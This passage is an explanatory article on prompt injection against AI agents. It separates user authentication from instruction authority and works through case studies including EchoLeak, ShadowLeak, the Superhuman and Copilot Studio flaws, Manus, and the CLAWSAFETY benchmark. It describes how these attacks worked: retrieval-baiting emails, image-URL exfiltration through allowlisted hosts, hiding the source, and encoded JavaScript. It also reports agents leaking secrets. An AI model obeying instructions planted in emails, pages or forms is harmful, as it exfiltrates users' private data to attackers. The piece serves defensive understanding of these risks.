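# User authentication and content provenance in AI agents: who started the task, and whose text may give instructions

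## What signing in proves about an agent's instructions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as an email account, a search engine, a browser or a payment service. Each task begins with a request from a person, called the initiating user. In most products that person has signed in first. Signing in is a form of authentication, which means establishing who a person, an account or a program is. Companies have had decades to improve it, so when a log shows that an employee's account started a task, the employee very probably did start it.

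Most of the text that the agent then reads comes from other people, such as strangers' emails when it sorts mail or public reviews when it compares hotels. Authenticating the user establishes nothing about these people. Authorization, the companion check, determines whether a party may have an action done, and it too normally depends on the user's account. Neither check determines whether the agent should follow a third party's words once they are in the model's input. Instruction authority is the standing to give an agent instructions, and a party that has it is a principal. The user who started the task is a principal, and the developer who deployed the agent usually is too, but a person does not become one by emailing the user.

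### How an agent's context is put together

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. For an agent, that text is called the context, and it includes everything the model reads when it decides its next step, no matter who wrote it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how ordinary software around the model assembles the context.

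1. The developer's text, the system prompt, comes first. It describes the tools and sets guidelines for the agent's behaviour.
2. The software adds the user's request.
3. It sends the whole text to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call (a short piece of text that names a tool and its inputs).
4. If the model has returned a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
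5. The software sends the longer text back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

After a few rounds, the user's own sentence can be a small part of the text the agent has read. The rest may be emails, web pages and files.

Even a single tool result can contain text from more than one source. A mail tool typically returns an email as a record with named fields for sender, subject and body. Choi and colleagues point out that the mail service generates the sender field, while whoever wrote the email controls the subject and body. Only punctuation separates the fields. An ordinary program applies fixed rules to that punctuation, whereas a model interprets it. Choi and colleagues found that models can mistake a quotation mark inside the body for the end of the field, even after the software has flagged the quotation mark as plain text.

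Software also labels each message with a role, such as "developer", "user" or "tool". In the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) specified that the application always sets this label and the model never does. The label is therefore a fairly good record of which channel a message came through, but a poorer record of who wrote it, because the same document allowed the "user" role to serve as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

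The labels then become part of the text. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a layout called harmony, and the layout's documentation, of which IBM hosts a copy, shows a system message and a developer message written as one run of text, with special markers at the joins. This is because the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from a single sequence of tokens, with no separate input for material that it may read but must not follow. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Developers train models to give more weight to text under one marker than to text under another, but a model can still follow instructions in the text it was trained to give less weight.

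### Four questions about one email

In an invented case, Dana, who works in purchasing, signs in with a password and a code from her phone and asks her agent to summarise her inbox. The agent can read her mail, open her files and send messages from her address. In one of the thirty new emails, a man writing from an address she has never dealt with asks for the file of supplier prices to be forwarded to him.

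| Question | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task? | Dana | Her sign-in |
| Who wrote this passage? | Apparently a stranger | The mail service's record of the sending account, which is only a clue |
| May Dana read it? | Yes | It is in her own inbox |
| May its author give her agent instructions? | No | Neither Dana nor the developer has given him that standing |

Suppose the agent forwards the price file. Every check passes because Dana's sign-in was genuine, the agent presented a valid access token (the credential software uses in place of a password), and Dana is allowed to open the file and send mail to outside addresses. The log records that Dana sent the prices to a stranger. The checks covered Dana's identity and permissions, but none of them covered the man who wrote the request.

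Permission to read a message doesn't give the message authority to instruct the reader's agent. Access controls on an inbox only keep out unauthorized readers. Even if they work perfectly, a stranger's email to Dana could still steer Dana's agent, because Dana is allowed to read it.

The sender of a message is the account that transmitted it, but the author, the person or program that composed the words, may be somebody else. A forwarded thread can hold paragraphs by four people under one sender's name. Provenance covers where a piece of text came from, who wrote it and who could have altered it on the way. But even complete provenance would not settle the last row of the table. If Dana's company could prove exactly who the stranger was, he would still have no more right to her files than before. Published rules for AI models likewise give text that arrives through a tool no authority by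 default.

SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, applies this reasoning to corporate identity systems. Kale reviews the layers that companies now put around agents to establish who the agent is, what it may access, whose authority it uses and what has changed since login, and finds that none of them establishes whether the user asked for the action. He offers no measurements, but his list fits Dana's case well.

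His missing question still differs slightly from the last one in the table. If Dana tells the agent to follow the steps on the travel office's page, it will properly do things she never listed, because she has delegated limited instruction authority to a named source. A check that compared each action with Dana's original sentence would have to account for that delegation, or it would block work she asked for.

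### Text that may inform but not direct

The agent can still use the stranger's email as information, even though he has no authority to give it instructions. Dana asked for a summary, and a good one would include something like "a new contact is asking for the supplier price file", since she would probably like to know that somebody wants it. If she then replies "fine, send it to him", the agent has an instruction from a principal, because Dana decided to send the file, even though the choice of file and recipient came from the stranger's email.

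Evidence can properly change what an agent does as well as what it reports. Suppose Dana asks the agent to correct her calendar if any meetings have moved, and a colleague's email gives a new time for Thursday's meeting. The agent changes the entry because the colleague supplied a fact and Dana had already said what to do with such facts. In the price file case, by contrast, the stranger tried to set the agent's goal.

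This test works much better for narrow requests than for loose ones. If Dana says "deal with my inbox", nearly every request in her mail is arguably part of the job, so the people who wrote to her end up specifying the rest of the task. Even a clever check cannot fully fix this, because Dana has not decided which of their requests she wants carried out.

Whether someone may instruct an agent is also separate from whether their information is accurate. An agent that follows only its principals can still go wrong if a manager is mistaken or an email contains false data. Choi and colleagues studied attacks in which the planted text contains no instructions but is made to look like reliable data, for instance a second email from someone the user trusts. Against the strongest agent defences in their 2026 tests, the attack success rate (the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker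 wanted) was 0.0 to 0.7 percent for planted instructions and up to 50.0 percent for false data. Those defences were designed to stop agents from treating data as instructions, and they were much less effective at stopping agents from accepting false data as true.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

This kind of mistake predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers also wanted usage statistics, so they gave the compiler a licence to write in the system directory where it kept its statistics file. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler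 to write his debugging output there. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a valid licence, and the billing records were lost.

The customer was allowed to run the compiler, which was allowed to write in that directory. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep updating the list of them indefinitely.

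Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. The term "confused deputy" now usually means a program that holds authority from one party while another party leads it to misuse that authority. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for his own file, but cannot give it one for the billing file because he has none.

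Dana's agent is also a deputy, but here an outsider misuses the authority of the person who started the job, whereas at Tymshare the person who started the job misused the company's authority. Checking the initiating user's identity more closely would not have prevented either misuse.

Hardy's remedy only partly works for AI agents. His compiler had fixed code, so an engineer could decide in advance which permission went with which output. A model makes a new choice at each step, based on text that includes the stranger's. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason. He advises developers to constrain the agent's actions with ordinary, predictable software and, if the remaining risk is intolerable, to consider whether a language model suits the job at all.

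### The genuine cookie on a forged request

The same error has occurred in web browsers, in a form even closer to Dana's case because the victim really has signed in. When Dana signs in to her bank, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so that she doesn't have to sign in each time. Browsers have traditionally attached the cookie to any request sent to the bank, including requests triggered by pages on other sites. A hostile page can therefore include a form that submits to the bank's payment service, with the payee and amount already filled in. If Dana visits that page while she is signed in to the bank, her browser can submit the form with her cookie, and the bank will correctly identify her and make the payment.

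Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery, or CSRF. *Cookies* (Bingler, 2026), the internet's technical specification for cookies, traces it to a split between designation and authorization, in which the attacker names the action and the browser supplies the user's permission. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, by Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, calls the browsers confused deputies, which is Hardy's term.

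*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) reports that Gmail had a weakness of this type in late 2007. A malicious site could generate a request that Gmail treated as part of the visitor's own session. The paper also describes an attack that used the flaw to forward all of one man's email to the attacker, but a footnote says the man later repudiated the incident, so only the flaw should count as established.

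The bank had no way to tell which site composed the request, and a stronger password would not have changed that. Passwords and phone codes make it harder for someone else to sign in as Dana, but Dana had signed in herself. The attack worked without the attacker learning her password or cookie. A stronger sign-in method would still have produced a genuine cookie, and the browser would still have attached it to the forged request.

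One long-standing remedy supplies that sign with a secret token. The bank puts a hard-to-guess value in its own forms and refuses requests that arrive without it. Another remedy checks the Referer header, in which the browser reports the page a request came from. Barth and colleagues tested the header's reliability by placing advertisements that caused 283,945 browsers to contact their servers. The header was often missing over unencrypted connections, largely because of privacy concerns, but rarely over encrypted ones, where a strict check would have worked for 99.9 percent of the users they observed. They proposed a new Origin header that would identify the site a request came from without revealing the page's full address.

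Browsers now send the Origin header and the newer Sec-Fetch-Site header. As MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* explains, Sec-Fetch-Site indicates whether a request came from the same origin, a related site or an unrelated one, or whether the user started it directly. Valsorda (2025), in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, recommends that servers use it to refuse requests that would change something unless they come from the site's own pages, an origin on a trusted list or directly from the user.

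Barth and colleagues also described a variant that shows the risk of relying too much on a successful login. The attacker's page signs the victim in to the *attacker's* account with the correct username and password. The victim then types her searches, or her credit card number, into that account.

The origin check works because the browser writes the header, so the hostile page cannot change it, and because the browser records which page triggered each request. A similar check is harder for agents because when a model produces a tool call after reading thirty emails, nothing in the call reliably shows which passage led to it.

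A coarse label would not be enough either. Barth and colleagues considered an attacker who posts on an honest forum, so that his requests come from the forum's own origin. Dana's mail has the same problem because the stranger's message and her manager's both arrive through the mail tool, so the label "from the mail tool" wouldn't distinguish them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's context, written by someone without instruction authority, that the agent follows as an instruction. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, would follow an instruction in the passage. Willison (2022) proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and later credited an earlier use, on 13 May 2022, to a user called @himbodhisattva. In most early examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres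 and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic description of what they named indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user writes the injected text. They catalogued the routes by which such text reaches a model, including web pages, emails and passages that users copy and paste, and the possible harms, from data theft to false summaries. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Text on a web page could affect the Bing assistant even when the human reader could not see it.

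Choi and colleagues write the model as a function of the instructions *I* and the data *D*. An attacker places text in *D*, and the injection succeeds if the output is nearly what it would have been with the same text in *I*.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases in which a value typed into a form runs as a command. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model that would separate instructions from input in the same way. One GPT-3 model already accepted them separately, but it still followed instructions in the input. By April 2023, he thought a reliable separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture. David C also expects that developers may never be able to eliminate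 prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

On this definition, whether a sentence is an injection depends on its source, not its wording. If Dana's agent obeys "Please forward the price file" from a stranger's email, that is an injection, even though the same sentence would be an ordinary instruction if Dana typed it. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would miss this polite request, and David C warns that attackers can endlessly rephrase requests that do contain such phrases.

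He prefers a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. The stranger has no right to send Dana's files, so an agent that has opened his email would have none either. It could still finish the summary. But Dana could not have the same agent read her mail and then send the quarterly figures to her manager in the same run.

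## A stranger's email retrieved for a signed-in employee

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chat messages. Only people with an account at the company can use it. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could still get data out of Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's account of the flaw.

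"Zero-click" means the victim did not have to click anything. She did have to ask Copilot a question before the software would fetch the email and add it to the model's context. That question came from a real employee in a valid session.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both entries list the attack as requiring neither an account nor any action by the victim. There is no known case of criminals using it. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has "No" under "Exploited", and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed this. Victims would have been unlikely to notice a theft, because the attack would have looked like a broken image.

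*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. The only known use was Aim's own demonstration, though "weaponized" suggests a real theft. Reddy and Gujral worked from public documents and did not reproduce the attack.

### How retrieval puts a passage in the context

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds text relevant to the user's question and adds it to the context before the model answers. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Microsoft has not published the details of its search, but a common design works as follows.

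1. Software cuts each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. An encoder, which is a separate model, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). Passages about similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When the user asks a question, the encoder turns it into a vector too. The software then scores each passage *p* against the question *q* by cosine similarity, (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|). The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
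4. The software removes passages that the user has no permission to read.
5. It copies the highest-scoring passages that remain into the context.

This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds or thousands. Dana, the purchasing employee from the earlier case, asks "How do I apply for parental leave?", and the encoder gives her question the vector (0.8, 0.6). A passage in a stranger's email has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Every vector here has a length of about 1, so the similarity between two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For the question and this passage, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The software keeps the three readable passages most similar to the question.

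| Passage | Vector | Similarity | May Dana read it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR's private notes on a colleague's leave | (0.88, 0.47) | 0.99 | No | Removed |
| "Guide to leave" in a stranger's email | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | Yes | First |
| Leave page of the company handbook | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | Yes | Second |
| Manager's email about holiday cover | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | Yes | Third |
| Supplier price list | (0, 1) | 0.60 | Yes | Left out |

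The permission filter correctly kept HR's private notes from Dana, but the stranger's passage still ranked above the company's handbook.

Neither the score nor the permission depends on whether the stranger may instruct Dana's agent. The encoder receives only the words, so the same paragraph would get the same score whether HR or the stranger wrote it. Raising the minimum score to 0.95 would make things worse here, because it would drop the handbook and keep the stranger's email. The permission check looks for Dana on the list of people who may open the document, and she is on it because the stranger sent her the email.

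The stranger therefore has a good deal of control over both results. He can word the email to match questions that employees are likely to ask, and he gives an employee access to it by sending it to them.

Aim's researchers did much the same. They wrote one long email so that the software would split it into many passages. Its sections had headings about common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and each section repeated the same instructions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

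The researchers had also considered a subtler method using odd spellings. With one of OpenAI's encoders, they found that altering a text's characters could reduce its similarity to the original to 0.7, though they expected a language model to understand both versions. An attacker could in theory use such variants to cover more subjects. But the researchers did not know which encoder Copilot used, and the plain headings worked well enough.

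### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Once the email was in the context, the attacker still needed a way to get data out. Copilot could not send email on its own, but it could put links and images in its answers. A web address can carry data because the receiving server can log the whole address. In the email, the attacker instructed Copilot to find the most sensitive information in the context and write it into an address on the attacker's server.

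Aim first had Copilot present this address as a link, which the employee would have had to click. The researchers then switched to an image, because a browser loads images automatically. The table shows the final version of the attack.

| Stage | Check | What the check tested | Why the attack passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Prompt-injection classifier | Whether the text resembled an attack on an AI system | The email addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI |
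| The employee asks a question | Sign-in and read permission | Whether she was an employee and could read the email | She was, and she could |
| The model reads the email alongside company data | None on the email's authority | Nothing | The model followed the email's instructions |
| Copilot writes its answer | Link filter | Whether the answer contained an external address in the usual notation | The answer used a less common notation |
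| The browser displays the answer | Content security policy | Whether the image came from an approved host | The address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service |
| The employee reads the answer | Source references | Which documents the answer acknowledged | The email had told Copilot not to mention it |

The classifier came closest to testing whether the sender had the authority to give instructions, but it classified the email by its wording. Ravia concedes that a reader could easily take the email's instructions as meant for its human recipient, which makes such an email inherently hard to detect.

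A website's content security policy lists the hosts from which the browser may load material. Microsoft's list did not include the attacker's server, so the browser would not load the image directly. Aim then looked for a listed host that would forward the request. A SharePoint service would do so only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service would fetch an outside address without that step.

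That made the Teams service a confused deputy too. Microsoft had put the service on the list, and the attacker used it to reach a server that was not on the list. The policy correctly identified the host the browser was contacting, but it did not check who had chosen the address or what data the address contained.

Ravia calls the middle step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a low-privileged user of an operating system who runs a program with higher privileges than his own. Hardy's compiler was such a program. The consent condition matters because Dana might well want to combine an outsider's email with company data, for instance to compare a supplier's offer with last year's prices. In EchoLeak, the outsider made that choice instead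 of the user.

### The repair

Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May 2025, about four months after Aim's report, and Reddy and Gujral mention partial repairs in April. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, when customers had nothing to install or change.

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began to strip the less common kind of link, along with embedded images, from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. The first change closes the route that Aim used. The second comes closer to addressing the cause because it takes account of where the text came from, but it excludes that text altogether. Neither change would let a model read a stranger's email while reliably ignoring the instructions in it.

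### Whether a stronger login would have helped

Multi-factor login would not have stopped Aim's attack, because the attack did not involve signing in as anyone. Verifying the sender's address would not have stopped it either, because a stranger can send email from a verified address.

A shorter login session would have made the employee sign in more often, but the email would have stayed in her mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it in the next session. Shorter conversations might have helped a little by leaving less to steal, since Ravia says the attack could expose anything in the context, including the whole chat history. But they would only have limited how much text the model received, and the employee's login could have lasted just as long.

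Narrower read rights would have reduced the damage. Copilot works with the user's existing permissions, as eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes in its coverage of a separate flaw, so an employee who can open fewer files has fewer to lose. This is a good reason to remove access that people don't need, but Dana works in purchasing and needs both the supplier prices and email from outside the company. A stranger's message and the price list can therefore still end up in the same context.

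Ravia goes further and says that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Aim has an interest in this conclusion because it has developed its own guardrails against such attacks, but the conclusion seems right for logins and ordinary permissions.

Restricting sources by provenance would have been much more likely to work. Reddy and Gujral suggest that software sort sources into tiers of trust and answer each question from a single tier. The software would use internal sources by default and outside email only when the user explicitly asked for it. Under this rule, the handbook page would come first in Dana's ranking, and the stranger's passage would not appear.

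Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. But their matrix of defences marks defaulting to internal sources as failing against zero-click theft. They describe the matrix as a record of tests in one passage, but elsewhere call it theoretical and state that they ran no experiments. The claim in the text is more convincing, because a model cannot follow instructions in an email that never enters its context.

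The rule has drawbacks. If Dana asks whether a supplier has accepted the new terms, she will have to remember to include outside email. If she asks for a summary of her inbox, the strangers' emails are part of what she wants, so their instructions will be back in the context. The tiers would still help then, but only if the software also kept company files and earlier answers about them out of the conversation. This would be a practical version of David C's rule on dropping privileges.

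The other approach is to let the model read everything but block the routes by which data can leave. In a note on Ravia's report, Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a route for sending data out. Removing that route would have stopped the theft without anyone having to decide whose instructions counted. A more selective version of this approach checks the origin of outgoing data.

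But a browser policy can't close every route. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT Deep Research, an agent that could read a user's Gmail and visit websites. An email with instructions hidden from view could make the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. The agent made this request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own computers might have no record of it. The provider fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and the case is not evidence that attackers used it on real victims.

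### The same pattern in 2026

Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an almost identical case from early 2026. A user asked the mail assistant Superhuman AI to summarise recent messages, and an untrusted email made it submit the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's Google Form. The security policy allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts forms that accept data through a web address. As with Copilot, the policy allowed a host without accounting for everything it could do. Superhuman issued a fix.

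Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, had a similar flaw that could be exploited through a SharePoint form instead of an email. Researchers at Capsule Security found that text typed into the form could override an agent's intended task, after which the agent could look up customer records and email them out, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Claw Times reports that Capsule notified Microsoft of the flaw on 24 November 2025 and that Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. It also reports that the patch did not fully prevent data theft, but this claim is unconfirmed.

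The official record for CVE-2026-21520, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives a severity of 7.5 and includes a US government assessment from 24 January that lists no exploitation. The attacker needed no account, because the agent used access granted by the company that had deployed it to follow instructions from whoever had filled in the form.

MITRE files the flaw under command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralise special characters or other elements in a command. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the same category for EchoLeak. The label fits the outcome, because outside text worked as a command, but the remedy it suggests, like the one for SQL injection, does not carry over to language models.

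Capsule found a related flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. Claw Times reports that Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. This at least lets a person stop a message before it goes out, provided the confirmation request clearly shows the message and its recipients.

In Manus, an agent that users can connect to Gmail, such a safeguard acted late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests in which security researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with hidden instructions. Manus recognised the email as malicious and told the account's owner, but Salt Labs concluded that the agent had already been trying to follow the instructions when a security mechanism stopped it because the action seemed dangerous. The sender had no authority to instruct Manus, but that was not why the mechanism stopped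 it.

Salt Labs then looked for instructions that the mechanism would not detect in time. Several disguises failed before the researchers tried an obscure way of encoding JavaScript. When Manus decoded the stranger's email, it ran the content as code on the server, inside the agent's working environment. The code was a harmless test statement, and Manus warned the owner only after the code had run. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

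## A message from a verified colleague

EchoLeak began with a stranger's email, so one response is to authenticate the sender as well as the user. If Dana's agent acted only on requests that provably came from inside her company, it would reject the stranger's request for the price file. It would still accept a colleague's request, and anything else sent from a colleague's account.

### What mail authentication verifies

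An email has two sender addresses. The sending server gives one during delivery, as the return address for undeliverable mail, and most readers never see it. The other is the From address at the top of the message. The original mail protocols let a sender write almost anything in both. Three later specifications, published in the numbered RFC series of internet technical documents, restrict this, and receiving servers usually apply them together.

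| Specification | What the receiving server checks | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| SPF, Sender Policy Framework (RFC 7208) | Whether the sending server is on a list published by the domain in the return address | That domain allows this server to send its mail |
| DKIM, DomainKeys Identified Mail (RFC 6376) | Whether a digital signature fits the message, using a public key published by the signing domain | The signing domain took responsibility for the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since |
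| DMARC, Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (first published as RFC 7489) | Whether SPF or DKIM passed for a domain that agrees with the visible From address | The domain in the From address is genuine |

DMARC passes if either SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that belongs to the same organisation as the domain in the From address. The owner of the From domain can also publish a policy asking other servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

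Suppose a fraudster puts the domain of Dana's company in the From address but sends the message from his own server. SPF and DKIM may both pass for his own domain, but DMARC protects against this forgery by failing the message, because his domain doesn't match the one in the From address. He can instead register a domain that looks like the company's, and all three checks will correctly pass for it.

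The checks also verify only the domain. They can show that a message from Priya, Dana's manager, came through the company's mail system, but that system has to make sure that only Priya can send from her address. None of the checks verifies the display name, the free text that many mail programs show in place of the address.

In October 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that the email security company Barracuda had analysed a phishing email with the same mailbox in its From and To fields. The email came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it get past reputation-based filters. It had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for any AI assistant that summarised the inbox. Those instructions could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

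Infosecurity Magazine does not report whether the email passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC. An enforced DMARC policy should have caught a forged address, but all three checks could have passed if the attacker controlled the mailbox. In either case, the sample is a reason not to let an agent treat mail from the user's own address as the user's instructions, which a developer might do because people send themselves notes. Matching sender and recipient addresses are poor evidence that the user wrote the message, because anyone who can forge the sender field can copy the recipient's address into it.

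### Genuine accounts and other people's words

A hijacked account passes every check in the table. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a test of such a hijacking, and IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* summarises it. The testers took over an executive's account by stealing a session token, the credential that keeps a browser signed in. They asked the account's AI assistant about recent financial activity and found a pending payment of $247,500. They then used the assistant and the executive's mailbox to ask the finance team to send the payment to a different bank account.

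In the scenario, the finance team complied. A forwarding rule diverted the team's replies to the attackers, so the executive never saw a request for confirmation. According to ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*, the attack went undetected because all the emails came from legitimate, properly authenticated accounts.

User authentication had failed here too, because the attacker was giving the assistant its tasks. Better session protection could have prevented the takeover, but it would not help in Dana's case, where Dana herself was the user and her agent read a stranger's email.

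Forwarding can make email checks misleading even when nobody has stolen anything. Suppose Priya forwards a supplier's email to Dana with "see below" at the top. The company's server signs the whole message, including the supplier's paragraphs. The signature proves that those paragraphs passed through the company's mail system, but it doesn't show who wrote them. Automatic forwarding can cause the opposite error, where a colleague's own message fails a check. If the message reaches Dana through an outside forwarding service, SPF will often fail because that service isn't on the company's list.

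Finally, the colleague may be exactly who he appears to be. Tom in marketing writes to Dana from his own account, in his own words, and asks for the supplier price file. The message is genuine, but Tom has no more right to command Dana's agent than to sit down at her desk and send the file himself. Even Priya, who can tell Dana to send it, is normally instructing Dana rather than the agent. Her seniority lets her instruct the agent only if Dana or the company has set it up that way.

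### How models treat email from colleagues

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) found that current models give weight to an apparent colleague's name. The benchmark has 120 cases set in simulated workplaces in software, finance, healthcare, law and computer infrastructure. In each case, the attacker plants text in a web page, an email that appears to come from a trusted sender, or a skill file (operating procedures that the agent loads as guidance).

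The main tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. Wei and colleagues ran all the cases with five models on OpenClaw, and with one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two other frameworks. They ran each case three times, for a total of 2,520 runs. They took the majority result for each case and counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action.

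| Model and framework | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% |
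| Average of the seven rows | 69.4% | 60.5% | 38.4% |

The published averages include Sonnet 4.6 three times. Counting each model once, on OpenClaw only, gives averages of 75.5 percent for skill files, 60.5 percent for email and 43.0 percent for web pages. The ranking of the channels also depends on the software around the model. On Nanobot, Sonnet 4.6 was more vulnerable to email than to skill files.

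Wei and colleagues assumed the attacker had successfully spoofed a trusted sender, and they describe no mail authentication in the tests. The email figures therefore show what can happen once an agent believes the sender is genuine. Each planted email sat among 14 to 20 ordinary ones. The agent read it after more than 40 turns of routine work. The user then asked for reports and draft emails, and the agent could copy secrets into them.

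Their appendix on email describes several designs that failed. Models flagged early emails that asked outright for credentials, no matter how much authority the apparent sender had. In a later version, an email from the treasurer, the most trusted sender in that workplace, asked for a change to payment details. The agent compared the new value with five other sources in the workspace, found that none matched, and flagged the email as likely fraud. Pointing the agent to a planted file with the false value failed for the same reason.

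The attack worked when the false bank routing number appeared in two sets of meeting notes, an audit trail, a list of payees and a reminder email. The agent defended itself by comparing claims across sources, which is sensible but fails if the attacker can write to enough of them. This version is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark's stated rule that the attacker controls only one channel. An outsider who can only send email cannot edit the company's meeting notes, so the email success rates may overstate the danger from such an attacker.

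Higher rank did not make a sender more persuasive. In one finance case, Sonnet 4.6 disclosed configuration data after a request from the treasurer but not after one from the chief financial officer, who outranks him. Junior staff and automated accounts were even less persuasive. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model judges whether a request is plausible for someone in that job. However, the treasurer asked for a routine cross-check, while the chief financial officer made a broader request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank. The appendix also reports that specific requests work better than vague ones.

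A second experiment tested names more directly, running Sonnet 4.6 on eight cases with five planted secrets each. When the workspace identified colleagues by the names in the emails, the agent leaked all 40 secrets. When the researchers replaced the names in the workspace with job titles and left the adversarial content unchanged, it leaked 19. Wei and colleagues say the number fell because the agent could no longer match the email's sender to a known colleague. They call this identity verification, but the agent was only matching names, and an attacker who knows the staff list can supply a matching name.

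They also found that Sonnet 4.6 checked commands much more carefully than statements. The test used three web pages that looked alike. Two contained an instruction to update a record, and the agent checked the claim against other sources and refused. The third contained a false statement that a recorded value did not match the live system, and the agent repeated it in a report to a vice-president. There were only three cases, and none involved email, but they show how a colleague's message could do harm without giving any order. If Tom falsely says that a supplier has changed its terms, he could mislead Dana's agent even if he has no authority to instruct it.

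### A copied display name

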